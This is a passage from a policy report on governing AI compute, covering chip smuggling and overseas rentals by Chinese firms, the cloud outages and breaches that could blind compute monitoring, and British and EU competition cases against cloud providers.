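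Nobody has established that Nvidia chips sold to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, were diverted in breach of US export rules. US officials began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. The criminal investigation continues, but the authorities had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its trade blacklist, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys US export rules and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Malaysia is also investigating, though its prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country, according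 to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

The alleged losses in these cases happened after Nvidia's chips had passed to a server maker or a small cloud company. Prosecutors in Singapore have also charged several resellers and their managers over servers that may contain restricted chips, and those cases are still open.

Nvidia's own staff may bear some blame, however. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over illegal server exports to China. The nine include an Nvidia manager whom prosecutors call the "key figure" in authorising the release of the chips. The court has yet to rule. The case involves 74 servers that reached China. At eight chips per server, they would hold about 600 chips, so the case barely affects the total.

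These cases suggest that concentration among chip designers helps investigators after the fact more than it prevents losses. Nvidia could count a customer's chips and cut off its supply, but after a sale, many less prominent firms hold the chips. Nvidia also has a mixed incentive to look closely, because it earns revenue from suspicious customers. After the Megaspeed case became prominent, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client. Nvidia has since set up a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls.

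The US government has limited means to enforce export controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in just three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year for enforcement.

### Renting abroad

Chinese companies have probably obtained more computing power by renting chips in other countries than by smuggling them. Until the November 2026 rule described in the previous section, this was generally legal. ChinaTalk estimated the amount by adding up known and suspected projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and allowing for undiscovered ones:

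| Source of China's compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million. The upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies could have rented out after supplying the leading American laboratories. News reports support the lower figure, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it.

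Chinese companies can use the rented chips to train models as well as to answer users' questions. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use the chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data back and forth. That delay should matter little, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other and only the results have to travel to China.

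Much of this computing does not take place at small firms. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Malaysia that involves ByteDance and the hyperscaler Oracle. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. In an essay quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026), Michelle Nie of CNAS recounts that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. She writes that the public found out only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Oversight failed in these cases because no rule required the companies to report such customers.

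ChinaTalk considers Chinese access to small cloud companies the least understood part of the estimate, and a know-your-customer duty would have to cover many of these companies. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is about 37,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly fifty times the limit in the November rule, so the rule applies to deals of that size. All these estimates predate the rule, and nobody has yet measured how much Chinese companies have cut their rentals because of it.

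### Whether AI development will leave the largest firms

Even perfect control over today's large firms would lose value if other firms could do the same work. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) examined this possibility when the leading developers seemed to be gaining less from ever larger pretraining runs. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it, and rules such as the EU's 10^25 threshold are based on the assumption that this stage drives progress.

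Caputo argued that if larger training runs stopped producing better models, smaller companies would catch up with the leaders. The leaders would need fewer of the scarce chips, so prices would fall, and some of their researchers would leave to found competitors. Regulators now know which few companies to watch, but they would then have to monitor many more and would miss some risks. Caputo thought China might handle this better because its government already keeps a registry of algorithms from many companies.

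Caputo also gave reasons to doubt this outcome. Newer methods make a model do more computing while it answers a question, or train it on text produced by other models, and both give an advantage to companies with a lot of compute. If AI can do AI research, more compute might also lead to new ideas.

The evidence since then supports parts of both arguments. Leading models have improved greatly since 2025, so smaller firms have had to catch up with an advancing frontier. But the best models no longer require enormous training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. He credited better algorithms with most of the recent progress but still called compute perhaps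 the most important resource for AI research.

A rule that covered only training runs above 10^26 operations, as President Biden's order did, would therefore have missed most of those models. Anthropic is much easier to find, because the compute it was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about three days at 34% of peak speed.

This suggests that a company's total compute is now a better sign of a leading developer than the size of its largest training run. The largest developers' compute has continued to grow because they need it for experiments and serving users as well as training. The share of the world's compute owned by hyperscalers also rose during 2024 and 2025, whereas Caputo had feared that compute would spread out.

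Better algorithms let more developers achieve any given ability, even as the largest developers keep growing. Rules that target the most capable developers can therefore rely on concentration for longer than rules against a specific dangerous ability can.

### Pooling smaller sites

Large training runs used to need one large site, which made them easier to find. Distributed training lets data centers in different places work on the same run. According to a July 2026 report from the research organisation RAND, quoted in Chip Briefing, distributed training techniques have matured rapidly since 2023.

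RAND researchers estimated that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents of operational capacity at the start of 2026, against 1.4 million in the United States. Both figures are far below what Epoch AI's data imply, so the contrast between them is more informative than the totals. Europe's chips sit in clusters too small for the most advanced training. The researchers found that distributed training adds no chips, but it determines whether Europe can use the ones it has for a single large run.

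Splitting a training run across many buildings makes it riskier for a regulator to ignore small sites. A registry that counts chips is less affected, since a run needs about as many chips in twenty buildings as in one, and somewhat more if the connections are slow. Rules that apply only to large buildings are the most affected, unless they add up the capacity of linked sites, as the November rule does.

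### How much a rule can leave uncovered

The share of compute that a rule can safely ignore depends on what it is meant to prevent. For a ban on training runs above a certain size, the uncovered chips must be too few to complete one such run in a reasonable time:

largest safe remainder = banned operations ÷ (operations per chip in that time × chips in the world)

An H100 running at 34% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. With 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, the limits are:

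| Training run the rule bans | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 3,800 | 0.02% |
| 10^26 operations | 38,000 | 0.2% |
| 10^27 operations | 380,000 | 2% |
| 10^28 operations | 3.8 million | 19% |

Rules that cover only the five hyperscalers leave out 29% of the world's compute, which is too much for any ban in this table. Smuggled chips alone, at the median estimate of about 3%, would be enough to break a ban on runs of 10^27 operations. These comparisons assume that one party controls all the uncovered chips and can link them well, which is far from true today. Smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, and ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a cluster built from them. Distributed training makes scattered chips easier to use together, and better algorithms reduce the share of compute that can safely go uncovered. If a given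 ability needs a third as much compute each year, an uncovered share of 2% that is safe now would have to fall to about 0.2% in two years.

Rules that require the leading developers to report their work can leave much more computing power uncovered, and they work reasonably well even if they miss thousands of smaller clusters. Even the smallest of the five largest developers was using about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a company could hardly acquire that many without a supplier or landlord noticing.

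Export controls are meant to limit one country's compute, so their effectiveness should be measured by how much compute that country has. On Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggling gave China about 50% more compute than it would otherwise have had. The smuggled compute was only about 3% of the world's stock, so a global count would make the controls look 97% effective. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. No realistic level of coverage would stop someone who only wants to run a trained model.

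## Single points of failure

If a few providers do most of the monitoring, a fault in one provider's systems could hide a large part of the world's AI compute from governments at once. No government relies on this kind of monitoring at scale yet, so most of the evidence about this risk comes from outages, break-ins and attacks at the companies that would do it.

### Chokepoints and correlated failures

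A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops the whole system from working. What counts as one depends on which system you consider. If a startup rents all its chips in one building, a power cut there stops the startup but barely changes the world's supply of compute.

A single point of failure can break without anyone intending it, whereas a chokepoint lets someone cut others off on purpose. The lithography company ASML is both, because a government could block its exports or a fire at its factory could stop deliveries. The chips already in data centers would keep working in either case, so the shortage would take months to appear. A fault at a cloud provider, by contrast, can interrupt its customers' work within minutes.

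In a correlated failure, several suppliers fail together because of something they share, so having more suppliers doesn't help much. In July 2024, a fault on one power line in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centers, which together had been drawing about 1,500 megawatts, to disconnect from the grid almost simultaneously. They switched to backup power, but if the backup systems had shared a flaw too, all the data centers could have lost power. By contrast, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services both broke down in October 2025, nine days apart, but from unrelated causes.

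### The service can fail, and so can the oversight

A provider that monitors its customers does two jobs, and either can fail without the other:

| | Oversight works | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Service works | Normal operation | Chips run and nobody checks them |
| Service fails | Customers lose money, but monitors can see that the chips have stopped | Chips are idle, but records of earlier work may be missing |

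For a regulator, the most dangerous failure is one where monitoring stops working but the service keeps running. It is also the hardest to notice, because customers, who complain within minutes of an outage, have no reason to complain.

A government could require chips to stop whenever their monitoring stops, which engineers call failing closed. This prevents unmonitored computing, which failing open would allow, but it turns every monitoring fault into an outage. If all the large data centers needed permission from one central system to run, a bug there could halt AI services around the world, including those that hospitals and banks use. A fail-closed rule therefore suits large training runs, which can usually resume from a saved copy, better than services that people need immediately.

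### One provider or five

If one provider runs all AI compute and its monitoring has a 1% chance each year of failing unnoticed, there is a 1% chance each year that all of it goes unmonitored. The figure is only an illustration, since no public dataset records such failures.

Now suppose that five providers each run a fifth of the compute and fail independently:

chance that some compute goes unmonitored = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

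chance that all of it does = 0.01⁵ = one in ten billion

average share unmonitored = 5 × (1/5 × 1%) = 1%

The average is 1% in both cases. Concentration makes failures rarer and larger, and it greatly increases the chance of the worst case.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures this effect exactly when the providers are equally likely to fail and do so independently. If p is the chance of failure, the variance of the unmonitored share, which measures how far it tends to stray from its average, is:

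variance = p × (1 − p) × HHI ÷ 10,000

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. With p at 1%, it is about 10 percentage points for a single provider, 4.5 for five equal providers, and 3.4 at the score of about 1,180 estimated earlier for the ownership of AI compute.

Whether rare, large failures are worse than frequent, small ones depends on how much unmonitored compute it takes to do harm. A ban on training runs of 10^27 operations fails if someone can use about 2% of the world's compute unseen for 90 days. Any one of the five equal providers has ten times that much. A violator who could find a provider whose monitoring had failed and move there would have an opportunity in 4.9% of years with five providers and 1% with one. If the violator had to stay with one provider and couldn't tell whether that provider's monitoring worked, the chance would be 1% either way.

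An agreement between rival governments, however, is more robust with several providers than with one. If monitoring fails at one of five equally large providers, each side still has evidence about the other four-fifths of the compute. If it fails at the only provider, neither side has any evidence, and each may suspect the other of using the gap to race ahead. Having several providers also makes a failure easier to spot. A regulator might notice that one provider has stopped reporting suspicious customers while four others still do, but it can't make that comparison when there is only one provider.

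### When providers share a weakness

The one-in-ten-billion figure depends entirely on independence. Suppose that a tenth of each provider's failures come from a cause that hits all five at once. Each still has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, but the chance that they all fail together is now at least 0.1%:

| | One provider | Five independent providers | Five providers that share a tenth of their failures |
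|---|---|---|---|
| Some compute goes unmonitored | 1% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| All compute goes unmonitored | 1% | One in ten billion | One in a thousand |
| Average share unmonitored | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A small overlap in the causes of failure makes it ten million times more likely that all five providers fail at once than if their failures were independent. This is still ten times less likely than a failure with only one provider, so having five helps, but far less than a calculation assuming independence suggests. If all failures were shared, five providers would be no safer than one.

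Large providers use many of the same chips, which Nvidia designs and TSMC makes. If governments relied on security features in the chips to record what the chips compute, a flaw in one design could mislead inspectors at every company that uses it. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses cheap equipment to tap a server's memory and extract secret keys from the processor. An attacker can use these keys to fake the evidence that Nvidia chips are running in a protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the owner of a data center has.

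Providers also share power supplies. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, project that fewer than ten regions will account for nearly two-thirds of the electricity that six large American technology companies' data centers use in 2030. They divide each region's data center demand by its generating capacity to get an index of grid stress, and treat anything above 0.25 as high. Ireland scores about 0.5, Oregon is also above 0.25, and Virginia is between 0.20 and 0.30. Texas and Japan stay below 0.10 because their power systems are larger and more varied. These are projections, and a high score doesn't mean that the grid will fail. But several hyperscalers have large sites in Virginia, so counting owners overstates how independent their compute is.

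### Outages in 2025 and 2026

| Failure | Duration | Cause | What else went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud, Northern Virginia, 19–20 October 2025 | 14.5 hours | Timing error in software that updates addresses | Some customers could not sign in or contact support |
| Microsoft's cloud, worldwide, 29 October 2025 | 8 to 9 hours | Faulty configuration change | The portal for managing accounts failed |
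| Microsoft's OpenAI service, Sweden, 29 September 2026 | 6 hours | Software update that overloaded a shared system | Automatic checks restarted working servers |
| Google's cloud, London, 20 October 2026 | About 6 hours | Cable fault, then an error in the power controls | Banking apps and court video systems failed |
| Microsoft 365, worldwide, 12–13 November 2026 | Almost 24 hours | Dormant defect that heavy traffic triggered | Security and audit tools failed |

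The Amazon outage is the clearest case of a provider losing control of computers that kept running. It began in DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Three copies of a program, each in a separate group of data centers, kept the database's internet address up to date. One copy ran unusually late and installed an old set of addresses just as another was deleting old sets. This left the address blank, and none of the copies could repair it, according to Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Running three copies protects against a broken machine, but these copies ran the same software and changed the same record, so one design flaw disabled all three.

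During the outage, virtual machines that were already running kept working, but customers couldn't reliably start new ones. AWS also lost its links to many physical servers, and without a link nobody could change the state of the virtual machines on a server. AWS had restored all the links by 5:28 a.m., more than five hours after the trouble began. If a regulator had ordered AWS to stop a customer's training run that night, the normal controls might not have worked for hours. AWS could presumably still have cut the power, but that would have stopped other customers' work too.

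Microsoft's outage nine days later also made management controls unavailable, but for a different reason. A bad configuration change disabled Azure Front Door, a network that carries traffic between users and applications. Microsoft's management portal relied on it, and engineers had to move the portal off Front Door to restore access, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The Stack reported that the incident affected at least 20 services, including the one that manages access permissions, and that Microsoft marked it as critical in every region. Uptime Institute's *What the Azure outage revealed about internet fragility* (2025) explains that networks of this kind send traffic over one private system under common control instead of many independent ones. Microsoft engineers have since set a goal of returning Front Door to its last working configuration in about ten minutes.

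Automatic monitoring can also make a failure worse. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes two incidents in September 2026. In Sweden, a check tested whether each server could reach a database. Overloaded connections made working servers fail the test, so the system kept restarting them, which left fewer to handle the load. The next day, during a separate incident that disrupted management operations in 33 regions, another check approved network gateways before they were ready. Detecting a forbidden training run is much harder than what either check had to do.

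The outage with the widest reach was in November 2026. According to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026), it affected users in 74 countries and territories. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a dormant defect in the version of Windows on the gateway servers that handle email. Microsoft had deployed the defect worldwide months earlier, and its tests missed the problem because they used different traffic and less powerful machines.

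ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports that Microsoft runs two gateway systems, which it calls "independent and heterogeneous", so that each can take over from the other. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic moved to the gateway that also carried email. The extra load helped trigger a defect while 14% of that gateway's capacity was offline. As servers froze, the system sent their work to others, which froze in turn, until over 80% of the gateway's servers in North America had stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. The backup arrangement had connected two systems that were meant to fail separately. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that the network's internal barriers, which should have contained the problem, also failed.

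When Microsoft's service failed, some of its customers' oversight tools failed too. Jain's *Microsoft Outage Hit More Than Outlook* uses an incident log from the University of Pennsylvania to list what was affected, including tools that stop staff from sharing confidential data. Searches of audit records may also have failed. Jain stresses that Microsoft's disclosures don't show that customers were completely unprotected or that attackers took advantage of the outage.

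The outage hit office software and did not shut down AI clusters, so it is weak evidence about compute but better evidence about regulators, who use the same software as everyone else. It disrupted Australia's spy agency and federal police, according to CityNews, and some British police forces could not receive crime reports online. A regulator that received suspicious-customer reports by email could lose them if one of the companies it supervises had an outage.

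The effect of a day without monitoring would depend on the compute threshold being enforced. In 24 hours, 100,000 H100s at 34% of their peak speed perform about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. That is almost three times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, but only about 3% of the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order.

The public record of these failures comes mostly from the providers themselves. AWS promises a public summary when a problem has a broad and significant impact on customers and involves, for example, a large share of a service's infrastructure or a total loss of power. A fault in its checks on customers would probably not meet that standard if the service kept running normally. A government that relied on those checks would need a separate rule requiring providers to report such faults.

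### A stolen key at Microsoft

In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major hacks, reported in April 2024 that the hackers had a cryptographic key Microsoft had created in 2016 to confirm the identity of users with personal accounts. Because of a separate flaw, the key also worked for government and business accounts, so the hackers could open essentially any account on Microsoft's email service, anywhere in the world.

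The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department runs the export controls on AI chips. The hackers also took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks without Microsoft noticing. The State Department detected the intrusion with an alert it had written using detailed logs, which Microsoft at the time sold only to customers on a more expensive plan. Microsoft later gave more customers these logs at no extra charge.

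The board called the break-in preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had stopped replacing keys of this type in 2021, after the manual process caused a major outage. Keeping an old key in use avoided another outage, but the key became a security risk.

This breach is a better guide to oversight failures than any of the outages. The service worked normally throughout, and a customer with its own records noticed the problem when the company responsible for protecting the service did not. If cloud providers held files on every large AI customer, a similar break-in could reveal trade secrets and show which companies the government suspected. A hacker who could alter the files might also make a violator look innocent, though the board found no evidence of such tampering at Microsoft.

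### Drone strikes on data centers

In March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from the firefighting systems did more damage. Drones disrupted Amazon's sites in the region again weeks later, and customers had to move their work to Amazon data centers elsewhere.

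Gathering chips in fewer places gives an attacker fewer, more valuable targets, as the strikes show. Inspectors' cameras and other equipment would be in the same buildings, so an attack could destroy both the chips and the evidence about them. A government could then report that a strike had destroyed chips it had actually moved. To check this, inspectors would need to count the chips in the wreckage, possibly in a war zone.

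The risk of a single point of failure comes from having few sites, and having few owners need not increase it. Amazon's customers could move because the company has data centers in many countries. A small provider with two buildings in Bahrain might have had nowhere to move its customers.

### Clearing houses in finance

Financial regulators have already concentrated a market, partly to make it easier to monitor. In the 2008 crisis, banks and officials couldn't tell who owed what on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The insurer AIG had sold so much protection against bad debts that the US government initially lent it $85 billion. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed to route standard derivatives through clearing houses.

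When bank A sells to bank B through a clearing house, the clearing house buys from A and sells to B, so neither bank depends on the other to pay. It can also cancel offsetting debts, so if A owes B $100 million, B owes C the same amount and C owes A the same amount, nobody owes anything. Each member posts collateral, and the members pay into a shared fund for losses that the collateral doesn't cover.

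Central clearing worked well when the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. The London clearing house LCH took over about $9 trillion of Lehman's interest rate contracts and closed them out using only around a third of Lehman's collateral. No other member lost money on them.

But clearing houses also concentrate risk. In 2018 a single Norwegian power trader defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Sweden, and covering the loss took about €107 million from the other members' shared fund. In 1987 the company that guaranteed trades on Hong Kong's futures exchange couldn't cover its losses after the global stock market crash. Hong Kong closed its stock market for four days while the government arranged a rescue. Having several clearing houses offers less protection than it seems to, because the largest banks belong to many of them and one bank's default could cause losses at all of them.

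The comparison supports concentration only under certain conditions. A clearing house sees the trades it handles because it is a party to each one, whereas a cloud provider usually can't see what its customers compute. Clearing houses and their members also lose money directly when something goes wrong, while a provider whose monitoring fails may lose nothing. Regulators did not rely on clearing houses alone for information. The G20 also wanted banks to report derivatives, including those that no clearing house handled, to separate databases. Governments could likewise collect records of AI compute in one place without concentrating the compute itself.

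### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the main international review of AI risks, was commissioned by governments after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its section on market concentration and single points of failure warns mainly that finance, healthcare and other sectors might all use the same few AI models, so that one flaw could cause failures in all of them. It notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67% of the cloud market, and that researchers had no established way to model how such failures would spread. It suggests technical standards, audits and reporting duties but warns that they would be costly and complex.

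The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped the separate section when it narrowed its scope to risks from the most advanced AI. It lists single points of failure as one of ten challenges for policymakers, again mainly because many sectors use the same models. It adds that models from different developers may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways, and that wider use of AI has created more places where something could fail.

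*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes how British financial firms depend on a few AI model suppliers, which rely on even more concentrated infrastructure. Each firm may have good reasons for its choice of supplier, but together these choices leave the firms vulnerable to the same fault.

These discussions are mostly about service failures, but similarity between models also matters for oversight, because cloud providers may use AI to look for suspicious customers. If five providers used models with the same blind spot, a violator who found a way past one could get past all of them. Buying the models from five different developers might not prevent this.

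### Whether large providers fail less often

Large providers can afford better security and more backup than small ones. If they fail less often as a result, concentration lowers the average risk as well as changing how it is distributed. If a single large provider's monitoring in the example above failed unnoticed in only 0.1% of years, the average unmonitored share would be a tenth of what it is with the five smaller providers. The chance of losing all monitoring at once would be the same as for five providers that share a tenth of their failures. If the five failed independently, that chance would be far lower with them than with the single provider.

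Large providers are fairly reliable, according to outage data. Control Plane, which sells software for running applications on several clouds, counted 18 major outages at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*. The longest Microsoft outage lasted 22 hours and affected one region, so even a customer there lost only about 0.25% of the year to it. Control Plane had counted 62 major outages since January 2020, including those 18, so the yearly rate in 2026 was almost three times the average for the previous six years. Some of that rise may come from closer attention to outages or from growth in the services.

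These figures cover only four large companies, so they can't show whether large providers do better than small ones. They also measure service, and a provider with excellent service may have poor oversight. Microsoft promised in 2021 to spend $20 billion on security over five years, and the email break-in happened two years later. The review board found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, so size alone doesn't explain how secure a provider is.

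A regulator could directly measure how well a provider's monitoring works by sending test customers who rent chips under false identities or run work that should raise an alarm. If the provider caught all of 300 such customers, the regulator could be about 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of customers like them, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. To be equally confident that it missed fewer than 0.1%, the regulator would need about 3,000 test customers, all of them caught. Test customers would not reveal a fault that nobody had thought to test for, such as the one in Microsoft's email servers, which went unnoticed for more than three months.

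## Dependence on a few providers

After an outage, customers can usually wait for the service to come back. If a provider refuses to serve them at all, they have to manage without it, and some would manage far better than others. Dependence is the loss a party would suffer, after adjusting as well as it can, if a supplier stopped serving it:

dependence = losses during the move + cost of the move + extra costs afterwards

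Suppose a chatbot company pays a provider $10 million a year to rent Nvidia chips and could rent the same chips elsewhere within a week. If a cut-off would cost it $50,000 a day during that week and $100,000 for the move, its dependence is $450,000. A hospital group pays the same provider $1 million a year, but its patient database relies on features that no other provider offers. Rebuilding the database would take 270 days and cost $5 million, and the delay would cost another $20,000 a day, so its dependence is $10.4 million. The hospital group is about 23 times as dependent as the chatbot company, although it spends a tenth as much. With nine months' warning, it could rebuild the database before the cut-off and lose only the $5 million.

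Market share doesn't measure dependence, since a provider with 5% of the market can have customers who can't replace it. Share matters when many customers have to leave at once. Suppose a provider has 30% of the market and its rivals have a tenth of their capacity idle, which is 7% of the market. Any one of the provider's customers could move easily, but if the provider closed, the rivals would have room for fewer than a quarter of them.

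### Why customers rarely leave

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year, according to the *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). This doesn't prove that customers are dependent, because satisfied customers also stay, so the CMA looked at what leaving would involve.

One obstacle is the egress fee, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. At an illustrative five cents a gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs $50,000. The fees most burden small customers and those who store a lot of data relative to their spending.

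Data transfer fees hardly matter to an AI developer moving a model between cloud providers. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per number takes up about two terabytes, which would cost $100 to move. A half-finished training run, including the extra numbers needed to resume it, might take up 12 terabytes and cost $600 to move. Competition regulators can therefore push these fees down without making it much easier to evade a compute threshold by switching providers mid-run. The main difficulty in switching is finding thousands of linked chips at the second provider.

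Technical differences are a bigger obstacle. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, staff learn to use one cloud, and applications that run across two can suffer delays. In *Can Europe's Digital Markets Act and Data Act Rein in Cloud Hyperscalers?*, Tyagi (2026) also blames the free credits that large providers give new customers. The CMA concluded that these credits weren't harming competition but could if they grew.

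Software licences can also tie a customer to one cloud. Microsoft charges Amazon and Google more for some of its products than it charges some customers of its own cloud, so a company that relies on Windows Server may pay more to run it on a rival's cloud. Code written for Nvidia's chips, by contrast, runs in any cloud that has them, so it ties the developer to Nvidia more than to a cloud provider. Code written for Google's TPUs ties the developer more closely to Google, because few other companies rent them out.

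A chip shortage can leave a customer dependent on its provider even if its software would run anywhere. The CMA found that ordinary cloud servers and AI chips are not substitutes, so a developer that loses access to its AI chips has to get them from another provider.

### The British and European competition cases

On 31 July 2025 the CMA decided that competition in cloud services was not working well. Microsoft and Amazon each had 30 to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5 to 10%. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 1,825 to 3,300, so this market is more concentrated than the ownership of AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years.

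The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above the competitive level, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year on spending of £10.5 billion. The 5% was an illustration rather than an estimate of actual overpricing.

The CMA's decision is better evidence about businesses and public bodies than about AI developers. It found that only a small number of customers, mostly AI developers, rented AI chips, and that these rentals had not yet changed competition much.

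The CMA's inquiry group recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026, the CMA's Board decided not to investigate for the time being. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026), both companies had instead offered to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for customers who leave, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. They would also charge no more than cost for moving data between clouds that a customer uses side by side, and connect their data centers directly to each other's and Google's. Both agreed to write the fee changes into their contracts, so customers can enforce them without an order from the CMA.

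In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions around use*, the law firm Macfarlanes called the Board's choice a surprise and said it expected questions about whether the CMA was under-using its new powers.

The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, and in May it opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software. On 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, with a final decision due by February 2027. Microsoft disagrees and says its products are open and work with competing services. On cloud services, the CMA said the two companies had made meaningful improvements but could do more. In November it began collecting evidence on how developers manage access permissions and move applications between clouds, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

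A Microsoft spokesperson welcomed what the company called the CMA's acknowledgement that Microsoft's cloud position did not justify designation, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. The CMA did not go that far, since it is keeping a formal cloud investigation under review.

The EU has gone further towards binding rules. On 25 June 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, its rulebook for the largest digital platforms. The announcement, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), cites lock-in, high switching costs and many years of market leadership. It also calls the companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud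 procurement". Eleven months earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choices. The CMA expected that role to grow, so they may both have been right at the time. However, the Commission's announcement gives no figures for its stronger claim.

Neither cloud service meets the act's numerical thresholds for gatekeepers. Tyagi explains that those thresholds suit platforms that connect businesses with consumers, which cloud services don't do. The Commission can still designate a service on other evidence. ICLE, an American think tank that opposes the designations, argues that any prediction that AI will entrench the two companies needs specific, current reasoning to survive in court. It also points out that Britain examined the same companies and chose voluntary commitments, but this is weak support for its case because the CMA officials who ran the inquiry recommended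 the formal route.

Amazon says that European customers have plenty of choice and that gatekeeper designation could deter investment and innovation, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks deterring European investment and innovation*. Microsoft objects that the Commission is ignoring "the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini", Foo reports in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units*. Google's share has grown, but by the CMA's figures it was still at most a third of Amazon's or Microsoft's.

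The Commission had not announced a final decision by early December 2026. It had planned one for November, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech*. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* cites unnamed sources who now expect it within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply. Tyagi warns that few of the act's duties apply to cloud services. The EU's Data Act deals with switching more directly, and from January 2027 it will ban fees for changing provider.

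### AI developers whose landlords are rivals

The investors that rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic also sell competing AI models. If a supplier of half of Anthropic's compute withdrew, Anthropic would need to find almost 600,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere, based on its use at the end of 2025. That is about 70% of all the compute CoreWeave owned at the time, and nobody is likely to have that much idle. Anthropic could pause research to keep serving its users, or pause service to continue its research, but either would seriously harm the company.

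A sudden cut-off is unlikely, because the supplier would lose the rent and damage its own investment. A supplier with its own AI laboratory is more likely to put that laboratory first when chips are short. A developer that depends on a supplier also has good reason to keep quiet if it learns that the supplier is breaking a rule. Both developers rent from several suppliers, which reduces the loss that any one of them could cause.

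Developers' dependence on a few cloud providers makes those providers more effective enforcers of government rules. Competition policy that aims to reduce this dependence therefore conflicts with compute governance, although cheaper data transfers will change little for large developers while chips remain scarce.

### Governments as cloud customers

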